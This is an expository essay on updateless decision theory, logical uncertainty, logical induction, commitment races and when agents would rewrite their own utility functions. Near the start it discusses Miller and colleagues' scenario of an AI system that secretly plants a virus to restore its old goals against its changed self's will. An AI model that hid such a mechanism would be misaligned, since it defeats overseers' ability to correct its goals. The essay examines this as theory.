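Each change must also be acceptable under the agent's present utility function. After a raid, an agent with the revenge term would gain 2 by its original function if it removed the term and did not retaliate. If the agent judged changes only by its original function, it would remove the term just when it was supposed to retaliate, and the attacker would know this in advance. Retaliating still scores higher under the present function, so the agent keeps the term.

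Even this doesn't fully protect an ally. Suppose the paperclip maximiser could rewrite itself again to produce 90 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks instead of 50 of each. This outcome scores higher on both its original function, which gains 40 paperclips, and the shared function, which rises from 50 to 55. But the thumbtack maximiser loses 30 by its own original function. Miller and colleagues note that others will trust an agent less if its past functions have made its present one easier to change. The paperclip maximiser might even forbid its later self to add new restrictions on future changes, so that it could keep adapting to serve its original goal.

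Allies and attackers also have to consider that the agent may have hidden a way to restore its old utility function. Miller and colleagues imagine a system that really changes its utility function, but first hides a virus near its own code that will later restore the old one against the changed system's will. If an attacker thinks there is a probability s that the agent will have gone back to its old function by the time of a raid, it expects retaliation with probability 1 − s, so the revenge term deters it only if s is below 0.4.

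Since any agent could gain by hiding such a virus, others have reason to suspect even agents that haven't. The changed agent may also distrust its former self. In the opening story of Miller and colleagues' paper, the AI system doesn't remember hiding a virus, but realises that its former self could have given it false memories. It spends considerable computing resources searching for the virus and briefly considers destroying itself. These precautions reduce the benefit of the original rewrite.

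An agent that wants the option to change back could instead announce an expiry date. If others can see that its revenge term will lapse in ten years, the agent can still deter any raid it would have time to answer before then. But an attacker that can wait will raid after the term has lapsed.

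## What changes when the agent is uncertain about mathematics?

An agent with limited computing power is uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. This *logical uncertainty* arises because the agent may not have done the calculation that would derive a fact from what it already knows. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) opens with the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit, but nobody knows it, and a sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10.

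Ordinary probability theory requires an agent that is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. For any digit of pi, an agent that is sure of the rules of arithmetic would have to give the true value a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0, even if it hadn't calculated the digit. So a real agent can't have a prior in the textbook sense, although the definition of an updateless agent depends on one.

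### A mugging with a digit of pi

Soon after he published counterfactual mugging, Nesov restated it with a digit of pi in place of the coin. With the stakes used so far, Omega asks for $10 if the 10,000th decimal digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $100, provided the agent would have paid the $10 had it been even. The agent hasn't calculated the digit and gives even and odd a probability of 1/2 each, so the policy of paying is worth $45, as it was with the coin. The agent then calculates that the digit is 8, and Omega asks for the money.

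Unlike the coin landing tails, an odd 10,000th digit of pi is mathematically impossible. If Omega uses the digit instead of the coin, an agent that pays gives up $10 for the sake of a world that contradicts arithmetic. Nesov wanted to show that this shouldn't matter, because when the agent evaluated the policy, it couldn't tell which of the two worlds was impossible.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying Omega by considering successors. Suppose a program has to write another program that will meet Omega, will have time to calculate the digit, and will pass on its winnings. The first program only has to decide whether its successor pays. Choosing "pay" amounts to a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even, and any program willing to bet on digits at even odds would take it. A program that wants to do without such successors must therefore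 pay Omega itself, even once the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would need a permanent "logical prior", meaning probabilities for mathematical statements that it never revises, however much it calculates.

Some readers of that argument thought the puzzle itself was faulty. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do after calculating that it is even, and no correct calculation gives that result. The best policy depends on how Omega gets around this:

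| How Omega works out what the agent would do | Always pay | Never pay | Pay only if own calculation gives "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's program, including the calculation | $45 | $0 | $50 |
| Runs the program, but replaces the result with "even" | $45 | $0 | $0 |

In the top row, the agent does best by using its calculation. If the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay and loses nothing. If the digit is odd, Omega's copy of the agent calculates "odd" and pays, so the agent gets its $100. The bottom row is Nesov's version, the only one in which the agent has to ignore what it has calculated.

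Nesov's version can also violate Policy Fairness. The 10,001st digit of pi is 5. Suppose Omega uses this digit to play the game with two agents, one that always pays and one that pays only if it calculates "odd". Both agents would pay in any situation that can arise, because a correct calculation always gives 5. But Omega replaces the result with "even" and finds that the calculating agent would refuse, so it rewards only the agent that always pays. The calculating agent would gain by rewriting its code, though not necessarily its goals. One of Nesov's readers concluded that if such problems count, no decision procedure could be free of reasons to modify itself. A defender of Policy Fairness could reply that a policy should also list responses to false beliefs, which would give the two agents different policies.

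### A prior that has hardly begun to think

If the prior already contains all of mathematics, the agent knows from the start that the digit is 8, and the best policy is to refuse. If the prior contains very little mathematics, a reasoner that has hardly begun to think chooses the policy. Suppose this reasoner arbitrarily gives "even" a probability of 0.95. Paying then appears worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent commits to refusing a deal that it would have valued at $45 after a little more thought. Demski's essay *coherent care* lists the choice of which mathematical truths to include in the prior among the main philosophical questions for supporters of updateless decision theory.

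*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is the best-known model of how a reasoner's mathematical beliefs could improve. It relaxes a traditional test of rational belief, under which an agent's probabilities are faulty if a bookmaker can offer it bets that it will accept and that together are sure to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. Someone who has calculated the digits of pi can always win money from someone who hasn't. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent not be *easy* to exploit.

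A logical inductor works like a market in mathematical statements. Each statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and a share in it pays $1 if the statement is true. Programs called traders buy and sell shares, and the inductor sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the inductor keeps pricing "the nth digit of pi is even" at 0.95 for one digit after another. A trader could sell one share per digit for 95 cents and pay out $1 about half the time, gaining about 45 cents per digit, or $450 over a thousand digits. Its profit would grow without limit, so the inductor must eventually correct the price. But a single bad price lets the trader gain at most 95 cents, and the test rules out only unlimited profits. An inductor can therefore pass it after any finite number of early mistakes, so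 its early beliefs can be almost anything.

*a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why a reasoner that gives simpler patterns a higher probability favors the correct digits of pi even if it is never shown any mathematics. A short program can print every digit of pi. A sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe, so the reasoner considers it less likely. Withholding mathematics therefore doesn't leave the reasoner unsure enough to value the odd and even branches equally, as an updateless agent would need to.

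### Acting as if one had updated

Demski and colleagues suggest that a bad prior would do less harm if updateless agents could treat mathematical knowledge as they treat some ordinary evidence. They illustrate this with a mugging in which Omega's coin is biased, with every bias equally likely under the agent's prior. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts. As before, Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails.

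In one version, Omega decides whether to pay by asking what the agent would have done after seeing *these* practice tosses. Let h be the probability of heads given the tosses. Paying is then worth

```
100(1 − h) − 10h  =  100 − 110h
```

which is positive when h is below 10/11, or about 0.909. With this prior, an agent that has seen n tosses, all heads, puts the probability of another head at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads h is 0.9, so paying is worth $1 and the agent pays. After ten heads h is 11/12, so paying would lose it about 83 cents on average and it refuses. An updating agent asked to commit itself between the practice tosses and the real one would choose the same way.

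In the other version, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. On tails it pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Being willing to pay after a particular run of tosses now raises the agent's chance of a reward on tails whatever the practice tosses were. If that run has probability w under the prior, adding "pay" to its row of the policy contributes

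```
w × (0.5 × 100 − h × 10)  =  w × (50 − 10h)
```

This is positive even if h is 1, so the agent should pay no matter what it has seen. After ten heads in a row, it still pays the $10, even though it is almost sure that the coin favors heads.

The agent uses the same prior and the same rule in both versions. It lets the practice tosses affect its choice only when Omega does. More generally, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on a piece of information when its response to that information barely affects the outcomes or their probabilities in the branches where it would have learned something else.

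If mathematics worked the same way, an agent with poor early beliefs could still use most of what it later calculated. Suppose a long calculation gives a bridge's limit as ten tons, and nobody's behavior depends on what the agent would have done if the answer had been five. The agent can then rely on the calculation. It would need to go back to its early probabilities only if someone like Omega rewarded it for what it would have done if the result had been different.

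### What is missing

Nobody has shown how to make an agent reason updatelessly about mathematics. We can list what an agent might see when it watches coin tosses, but when it learns by calculating, the nearest equivalent to an observation is its whole set of beliefs. That set is too long for a logical inductor to have assigned it a probability, so the agent has no sensible probabilities for what it might observe.

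Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. His *Bayesian logical induction* keeps the market's prices for short statements and adds rules for the "large" ones that the market doesn't price. Learning tomorrow's price list then counts as an ordinary update on evidence. For any statement φ, today's probability has to equal the average of the prices it might have tomorrow:

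```
P_today(φ)  =  sum over price lists Q of
               P_today(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q[φ]
```

For example, if today's price for "the digit is even" is 0.5, the agent might think that tomorrow's will be 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. An updateless agent can then base the rows of its policy on future prices, such as "if my prices become Q, pay Omega".

The rules still allow foolish beliefs. An agent could satisfy the equation by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Before any change of mind that actually occurred, it would have considered that change impossible, and its policy would give no weight to anything it might learn. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete.

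An updateless agent also needs sound beliefs about large statements of the form "if my policy responds to price list Q by paying, I will gain $45". Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further rules would help. The first is that the expected total of two sums of money should equal the total of their expected values. The second, which Martín Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes something holds in every case should also believe it holds in each particular case, however long the description of that case.

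In a 2023 report, *Logically updateless decision-making*, Soto and Demski tried to build an updateless agent on logical induction. They added enough conditions to define one, but Demski and colleagues now call that version "not a very good one", and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem. The 2025 theorems therefore leave open whether an agent that is still learning mathematics would want to modify itself. In *coherent care*, Demski is still looking for a manageable next step.

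The unsigned manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to fill this gap with an agent based on Bayesian logical induction, but it relies on the same extra rules about large statements that Demski and colleagues only conjecture will work. It also uses a single day's prices to compare modifying the agent with leaving it alone. So even if its proofs are correct, they don't seem to cover an agent that values Omega's deal today and calculates the digit before it has to pay.

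### Updating on calculations only

One response, proposed by a commenter in a discussion of Soto's work, is for the agent to update on everything it calculates but stay updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would pay Omega when a real coin lands heads, but not when it has calculated that the digit is even.

The commenter's main reason was that this agent never has an incentive to avoid thinking clearly. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that updateless agents have no such incentive either. In his view, an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to information as its earlier self would have wanted. Suppose a quiz will pay $60 for the right answer to "is the digit even or odd?", and the agent expects to meet both the quiz and Omega. It can calculate the digit, answer correctly, and pay Omega if asked, which is worth $60 + $45 = $105. Without the calculation,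 it would have to guess and would expect only $30 + $45 = $75. An agent that updates on its calculations gets the $60 and nothing from Omega.

Soto agreed that the question is which actions should depend on the information, not whether to learn it. But he pointed out that an agent can separate its uses of a fact this neatly only if it knows in advance where the fact will come up, which it usually doesn't.

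The commenter accepted that an agent that updates on calculations would lose money in digit muggings, but thought such muggings would be rare. If they did come up, the agent could bind itself beforehand, for example by building another agent. Before it calculates the digit, a commitment to pay Omega is worth $45 to it, so it would buy one at any lower price. This agent therefore wants to modify itself, for the same reason that an updating agent wants to bind itself before Omega tosses a coin.

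To be useful, a commitment may also have to come early enough for others to anticipate it. A comment on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018) describes a logically updateless agent as committing "early in logical time", meaning after very little calculation.

Soto replied that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one. The earlier version of Chicken, in which two players who both dare get −9 each, shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent always works out what the other player will do and then makes its best reply. A player who knows this will dare, so the agent swerves and gets 1. If the agent instead commits itself to daring before it has worked out anything about the other player, it gets 5 unless the other has made the same commitment. When the probability of that is c, committing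 is worth

```
5(1 − c) − 9c  =  5 − 14c
```

which is more than 1 only if c is below 2/7, or about 29%. To estimate c well, the agent has to think carefully about the other player. But if it thinks carefully enough, it may discover that the other player has already committed itself, and then it will swerve. It has to act on a rough guess, and with a bad guess it may end up with −9 instead of 1.

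Soto also doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between calculation and observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that no clear boundary separates truths of logic from truths about the world. The commenter answered that we can distinguish what an agent works out internally from what reaches it through its senses. That line is clear enough, but it has the odd result that the agent responds differently to the same deal after learning the same fact. If the agent calculates that the 10,000th digit is 8, it refuses to pay Omega. If it reads the digit in a printed table, it has made an observation, so it pays.

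### If there were finitely many primes

We can fairly easily imagine a distant digit of pi being different, because hardly anything else we believe depends on it. Richard Ngo asked whether an agent should also pay if Omega's reward depends on what the agent would have done had there been only finitely many primes. Someone who knows enough mathematics to follow Omega's offer probably knows the proof that there are infinitely many. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors must be missing from the list.

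To believe that there are finitely many primes, the agent would have to give up some step of this proof, perhaps the rule that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. It would then have to change everything that depends on that rule. Different choices produce different agents, and some may pay Omega while others refuse. Ngo concluded that Omega would need to define this impossible case in a way the agent accepts as fair, and he found paying less tempting without such a definition.

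Much simpler cases have the same problem. One of Nesov's readers asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit, as children learn at school, would get 38. But a computer that multiplies in binary may never use the fact that 3 × 3 is 9, so it isn't clear what to change in its calculation. Nesov later suggested looking at everywhere an agent's reasoning depends on a fact before asking what would happen if the fact were different. That would help more with a digit that the agent calculates in one identifiable place than with the infinity of primes, which may influence its reasoning almost anywhere.

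Another proposal, from the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, uses the lengths of proofs. If the digit is in fact odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" can both be proved, because anything follows from a falsehood. Omega could accept whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the agent is simply programmed to pay, there is a short proof that it pays, while any proof that it refuses has to include the long calculation of the digit. But this method fails if the digit is easier to calculate than the agent's behavior. One participant replied that a digit that easy to calculate would be a poor substitute for a coin, because the agent would have known it before it could commit itself.

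*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) tries to score impossible theories. Each theory answers every mathematical question, possibly inconsistently, and its score is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A consistent theory scores 1. A statement gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it, so a false statement can score above zero. But Omega has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different, and a score for how nearly consistent an impossible world is doesn't determine how the agent behaves in it.

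These difficulties don't justify banning impossible suppositions altogether. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their own environment needs them. If a deterministic program will refuse Omega, then given its code and input, "this program pays" is as false as "the 10,000th digit is odd". Yet the program has to consider paying in order to choose. Their two attempts to formalize this reasoning use proof searches and diagrams of how facts depend on each other. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* considers what would follow from a solution to this problem about untaken actions, and offers a "somewhat plausible substitute" for being updateless about mathematics. So an agent that updates on its calculations avoids some of the harder cases, but it still needs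 to reason about what would happen if its own program gave a different output.

### Would a new utility function help?

An agent that updates on its calculations doesn't specifically need to change its goals to handle a single instance of the digit mugging. Any of three commitments would work: a stored rule that the agent can't revoke, a contract with a penalty above $10, or a term in its utility function that values paying Omega at more than $10. Under the agent's original utility function, each is worth $45, minus whatever the commitment uses up.

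The agent might want protection against every deal of this kind, whatever mathematical fact the deal depends on. It could then write its present uncertainty into its utility function, so that its later self values what it would have received if the mathematics had come out differently. For the digit, the new function would be

```
0.5 × (dollars if the digit is even)
  + 0.5 × (dollars if the digit is odd)
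```

After calculating that the digit is 8, the later self no longer believes the digit could be odd, but it still cares about the odd case. Paying scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 and refusing scores 0, so it pays. So an agent that updates all its beliefs can behave exactly like one updateless about the digit.

However, the new function needs a definition of "dollars if the digit is odd" that applies when the digit is even, so it has the same problem with impossible cases. It also needs a weight for each mathematical fact, which the agent has to take from its early beliefs. If the agent gave "even" a probability of 0.95 when it made the change, its later self would score paying at −4.5 and refuse. By then it might know that about half the digits of pi are even, but this wouldn't lead it to change the weights, because they would no longer be estimates of anything.

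## What if the agent's prior was wrong?

An agent can write probabilities into its utility function because its choices depend only on the two multiplied together. This gives it a way to correct a bad prior without changing the prior itself. Suppose p is the prior it has and q is a better one. If w ranges over the possible worlds and u(π, w) is the utility of following policy π in world w, then

```
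expected utility of π by q
    =  sum over w of  q(w) × u(π, w)
    =  sum over w of  p(w) × [ q(w)/p(w) × u(π, w) ]
```

The last line is an expected utility under the old prior p, with the utilities in each world multiplied by q/p. So an agent that keeps p and rescales its utility function in this way makes the same choices as an agent with the better prior q and the original utility function.

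Suppose the prior p gives two worlds probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and q gives them 0.5 each. Plan A yields a utility of 10 in the first world and 0 in the second, while plan B yields 0 in the first and 20 in the second. The rescaling multiplies utilities by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 in the first world and by 0.5/0.1 = 5 in the second.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior p, original utilities | 9 | 2 |
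| Prior q, original utilities | 5 | 10 |
| Prior p, rescaled utilities | 5 | 10 |

Nobody could detect the difference by offering the agent bets. If its payoff were a logarithmic score for accuracy, as in Dai's urn example, the rescaled agent would report a probability of 50% for the first world while believing it was 90%, because accuracy in the second world now matters nine times as much to it. According to a comment under *Geometric UDT*, a 2025 essay by Abram Demski, preferences always depend on both probabilities and utilities. The commenter adds that updateless decision theory makes the two even harder to separate, because an updateless agent's probabilities act like a "caring measure", showing how much it cares about each possible branch.

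The method fails if p gives a world a probability of zero, because zero times any utility is zero. A very small probability requires a very large multiplier. To treat a one-in-a-million world as an even chance, the agent would have to multiply every utility in that world by 500,000.

### Who would want the correction?

The agent judges the rescaling by its original utility function and p, which value plan A at 9 and plan B at 2. The rescaling would make its later self choose B, so the agent expects to lose 7 and refuses. Under q, the same rewrite gains 5, so the agent's wrong prior makes it refuse a correction that it needs only because that prior is wrong.

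An agent that doubts its prior still has no reason to rescale its utility function if it can already describe the alternative. If it thinks p and q are equally likely to be right, its real prior is their average, 0.7 and 0.3. Plan A is then worth 7 and plan B 6, so it still chooses A.

Someone else, such as a designer who believes q and can edit the agent's goals but not its beliefs, could have a reason to rewrite the agent's utility function. The agent might expect to find a better prior later, but it can't calculate the factors q/p before it knows q. It could plan to defer to its later self instead. Demski points out that Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what he believes, and that an agent can view its own future beliefs in the same way.

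In many problems the agent doesn't need a correction, because evidence makes up for the bad prior. Suppose it sees five independent signs before choosing, each three times as likely in the second world as in the first. With prior p, the probability of the second world rises to 27/28, so plan A is worth about 0.4 and plan B about 19.3. An updateless agent with prior p also plans to choose B after seeing these signs, provided that this choice doesn't affect what happens in other situations. A wrong prior does lasting damage when the choice does affect them, which is common when other agents predict what the agent will do.

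### Races to commit

In 2024, Martín Soto argued that every agent faces a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. The more its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to the facts. But others who foresee this dependence can take advantage of it. In Soto's view, any rule that tells an agent how far to let later knowledge guide its actions has to rely on beliefs. An updateless agent has to decide this from its prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

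In the earlier game of Chicken, both players get −9 if both dare, and if only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose each puts the probability that the other has committed to daring at 0.1. Each then values committing to dare at 5 − 14 × 0.1 = 3.6, compared with 1 for giving way, so both commit and both get −9. Neither has made a mistake by its own prior. If one of them had started with a probability of 0.4, it would have valued committing at −0.6 and given way, getting 1 while the other got 5.

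Situations like this can lead to a *commitment race*, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does. Both sides then have a reason to avoid thinking as well as waiting, because a side that thinks too carefully about the other may end up giving in.

Yudkowsky disputed this picture because he holds that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. He allowed an exception for a perverse agent that punishes others for what they have learned, but thought such an agent would lose as judged by its own values.

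Soto admitted that he had exaggerated when he called updateless agents "scared" of information, but his argument is about acting on information, not acquiring it. Each player in Chicken can discover that the other has committed to daring, but this doesn't help them if both had good reasons, by their priors, to ignore it.

A reader suggested making commitments unprofitable. Suppose the agent first proposes a fair coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each player. If the other player has already committed to daring, the agent dares too with probability x. The other player's expected payoff is then 5 − 14x, which is less than the coin toss would have given it if x is above 1/7. At x = 1/7, the agent's own expected payoff falls from 1 to about −0.43, but the agent rarely has to carry out the threat if others foresee it.

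Soto replied that the other player may have a different idea of what is fair and may punish the agent for not accepting it. Whether the policy works then depends on how common each idea of fairness is, which the agent must again judge by its prior. The proposal still seems useful against a player that only wants the larger payoff, but it helps less against one that sincerely believes it deserves more than 3.

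More intelligence may not solve the problem. Soto compares reaching a good agreement to beating a copy of oneself at the board game Go, which gets harder as one's skill improves. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. He estimates a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

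Soto also doubts that highly updateless agents would last, because they stake so much on their priors. He compares them to gamblers who maximise expected wealth. A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten even-money bets, with a 60% chance of winning each one, has an expected wealth of about 6.2 times the original stake but a 99.4% chance of ruin. Someone who stakes a fifth of their wealth each time has a lower expected wealth but is far more likely to survive. However, agents that update may lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, so Soto leaves open which kind would survive longer.

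### Revising the prior without updating

A prior can also be wrong because it leaves something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that have never thought of some important possibility. In its version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor dares only if Alice would respond by swerving, while a "crazy" one always dares.

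Let c be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. A policy of always daring is worth −10c to Alice, and a policy of giving way is worth −1, so she should give way when c is above 0.1. But suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare because she expects any predictor to foresee this and swerve. Only when the predictor dares does she realize that it might be crazy.

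A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its plan, while an *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 1/2, daring is worth −5 and she gives way. If she settles on 0.05, daring is worth −0.5, which is better than the −1 from giving way, so she dares. She does this even though she can work out that a normal predictor would have foreseen it and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy and they will crash. An updating agent would give way in both cases. Open-minded agents revise their prior when they think of something new, but they don't update it on what they observe.

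Rescaling Alice's utility function wouldn't have helped, because her original prior didn't include crazy predictors. She first has to think of them and give them some probability.

Macé and colleagues don't specify how Alice should choose that probability. One popular proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities fixed. If Alice had given two old possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and now gives a new one 0.5, the old ones become 0.3 and 0.2. Critics reply that becoming aware of a new possibility can also be evidence about which of the old ones is more likely. Alice might instead discover a better principle for setting priors. Macé and colleagues want open-minded agents to be able to adopt such principles too, but their formal definitions cover only new possibilities.

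Open-mindedness makes the agent exploitable. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will settle on 1/2 and give way, it will dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would allow such exploitation. That agent never gives a normal predictor a reason to dare, but by the revised prior its policy is worth −5 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept some exploitation.

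In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter who had written the original post on commitment races objected that the race would start again. Agents could commit to crazy strategies to make others aware of them, and the others would then revise their priors and give in. The reply was that an open-minded agent gives in only when it would have wanted to if it had known of the possibility from the start. This answers the charge that open-mindedness makes the agent worse off than full awareness would, but it doesn't end the race, because fully aware agents can get into commitment races too.

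Another reader suggested that Alice could reserve some probability for the hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong. Her critics and defenders agreed that this could make her more cautious about committing. But it wouldn't determine what she should do once she had thought of a specific alternative.

Alice may even want to close her own mind. Macé and colleagues think she would want this only if staying open-minded used more computing power, if she expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that she doesn't now endorse, or if others responded differently to closed-minded agents. Suppose she still believes that every predictor is normal, but suspects that one could get her later self to give way. By her present prior, giving way loses her 1. She could prevent it by adding to her utility function a term worth more than 9 for answering a dare with a dare. If she later came to think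 that half of all predictors are crazy, she would see the change as a mistake that lowered her expected payoff from −1 to −5. An open-minded agent can therefore have a reason to rewrite its utility function when its prior most needs revising.

### Lizards and weekly payments

Demski describes *Open-Minded Updatelessness* as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence, and he defended the idea in a 2024 essay. He first imagines that Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. With the stakes used so far, the agent pays $10 each week because the coin landed heads, and would have received $100 each week if it had landed tails. The agent's prior still gives tails a probability of 1/2, so it pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, after paying $1,000 for the sake of an outcome that never happened.

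Some readers felt no such doubt, since the weekly offer is just one large mugging paid in instalments. Demski came to find another example more persuasive. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of one in a million to Lizard World, where powerful lizards reward agents whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. The policy of paying is worth $45 if the agent is on Earth, so a reward above about $45 million would make the agent refuse.

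The agent doesn't change its mind when it sees that it is on Earth, because the lizards' reward depends on what it does there. The lizards might equally reward the agent for burning its own crops. An updating agent would ignore the lizards once it had ruled out being in their world, but an updateless one would burn its crops if the possible reward was large enough. Demski thinks that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and that a broad prior will probably include many such worlds.

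A reader objected that other lizards might reward the opposite behavior, so the effects would cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel. Another reader pointed out that updating agents also have trouble with strange hypotheses, such as a god who will reward them after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed, but argued that updateless agents have this problem in addition to the lizard problem.

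He considers two ways to let the agent learn. The agent could decide from beliefs that lag behind its current ones, so that it eventually stops giving weight to other branches. Or its prior could limit how much one branch can affect another. The first approach gives the agent a reason to bind itself, as with the slow-learning agent that stops paying Omega once its small reasoner catches up. The second requires a reason to believe that the limit holds in the real world.

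Demski's main argument for revising the prior is that we don't know which prior is right. Suppose people know exactly what they value and want to build an updateless AI system with their own prior, but they can't tell whether that prior is P1 or P2, though the system will be able to find out. If P2 is bad enough, a system that gives both priors equal weight forever could cause a catastrophe by the standard of P1. The designers would want the system to find out which prior is correct and then use only that one.

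One reader replied that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. Suppose opening one envelope gains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long calculation can identify which is which. The agent's best policy is to do the calculation and open the $100 envelope, or to open neither if it runs out of time. Demski accepted that this works when each hypothesis concerns only what happens in worlds where it is true. It fails when a hypothesis also makes payoffs depend on what the agent does in worlds where the hypothesis is false, as in the lizard example.

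In *Geometric UDT*, Demski proposes treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. The fallback is the policy that an updating agent would follow. For each alternative policy, the agent calculates how much expected utility each hypothesis gains over the fallback, by that hypothesis's own estimate, and chooses the policy with the largest product of gains. No hypothesis can do worse than under the fallback. The chosen policy also maximizes expected utility under some fixed prior, which he calls the fair prior to distinguish it from the agent's honest prior.

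A toy calculation in his earlier essay shows how the two priors can differ. Using smaller stakes than his, suppose Omega will visit five times and the agent starts with $50. If the agent pays k times, it ends up with 50 − 10k dollars on heads and 50 + 100k on tails. The product of these amounts is 2,500 if it never pays, 6,000 if it pays once, 7,500 if it pays twice and 7,000 if it pays three times, so it pays twice. A fixed prior allows this compromise only if paying and refusing have equal expected value under it, which requires a probability of 10/11 for heads instead of the honest 1/2.

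But this calculation treats having no money as the fallback. In *Geometric UDT*, the fallback is refusing every time. Compared with that, any payment leaves the heads side worse off, so a bargain between heads and tails would never include paying Omega. The agent would pay only if it counted "Omega tossed a fair coin" as a single hypothesis covering both outcomes. Whether it pays therefore depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses.

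Hypotheses that are exact opposites are also a problem for the bargain. Equally likely lizards with opposite wishes cancel out in an ordinary updateless calculation, but in the bargain any change that benefits one harms the other, so at best both gain nothing and the product of their gains is zero. A single such pair can make the agent indifferent between the fallback and changes that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski acknowledges this flaw and suggests that satisfying a "winning coalition" of hypotheses may be enough.

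### An updateless agent that prefers a different successor

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay objected that some updateless agents would choose to stop being updateless even if their prior was accurate. The objection concerns *evidential decision theory* (EDT), under which an agent judges an action by what it expects to happen given that it took that action. If two agents reason alike, one's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

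The argument comes from Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*. Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game for them. Each program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. Alice can choose a program that always keeps its dollar or an updateless evidential program that uses her prior. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will also choose an updateless program, and if he does, the two programs will almost certainly act alike. Neither side can see what the other has chosen.

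Alice's updateless program would pay. By her prior, its paying is evidence that Bob's program pays too, so the expected value of paying is −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4. But Alice doesn't think her choice of program is evidence of what Bob or his program will do. As she sees it, a program that pays just loses her $1, so she picks one that keeps the dollar. She could get the same result by giving the updateless program a utility function with a penalty of more than $4 for sending money.

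Finnveden expects the same to hold more widely when agents can't observe or predict each other. If the agents could see which programs the others had chosen, Alice would do much better with the updateless program.

Demski replied that whether an agent wants to stay unchanged always depends on assumptions. He thought one could rule out this case by assuming that an action and an earlier modification that forces it are evidence of the same things. He compared this to the idea that the world responds only to an agent's policy and not to its ritual of cognition. The commenter agreed that the assumption would probably be enough, but thought it was a big one. A person who programs an AI system to take some action probably reasons like other people, while a superintelligent system deciding on the same action a thousand years later probably reasons like other superintelligent systems. Alice's case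 therefore gives a reason, unrelated to a mistaken prior, to change a successor's goals, but only for agents that treat their choices as evidence in this way.

### Consistency and learning

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth argues that updatelessness takes the demand for consistency too far. He accepts that consistency is usually a good standard but notes that a consistent agent can still be wrong about everything. He regards a prior as just a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality.

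Wyeth isn't very worried about wrong priors in updating agents, because he thinks that reasonable priors tend to converge as evidence comes in. Updateless agents lose this protection if they keep every commitment they would have made at some earlier time. Wyeth asked many researchers how far back that time should be and found no agreement. On the strongest view, it comes before the agent exists, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the agent would know only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason. If its commitments also depend on its early mathematical beliefs, it could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth says he wouldn't build a robot that way.

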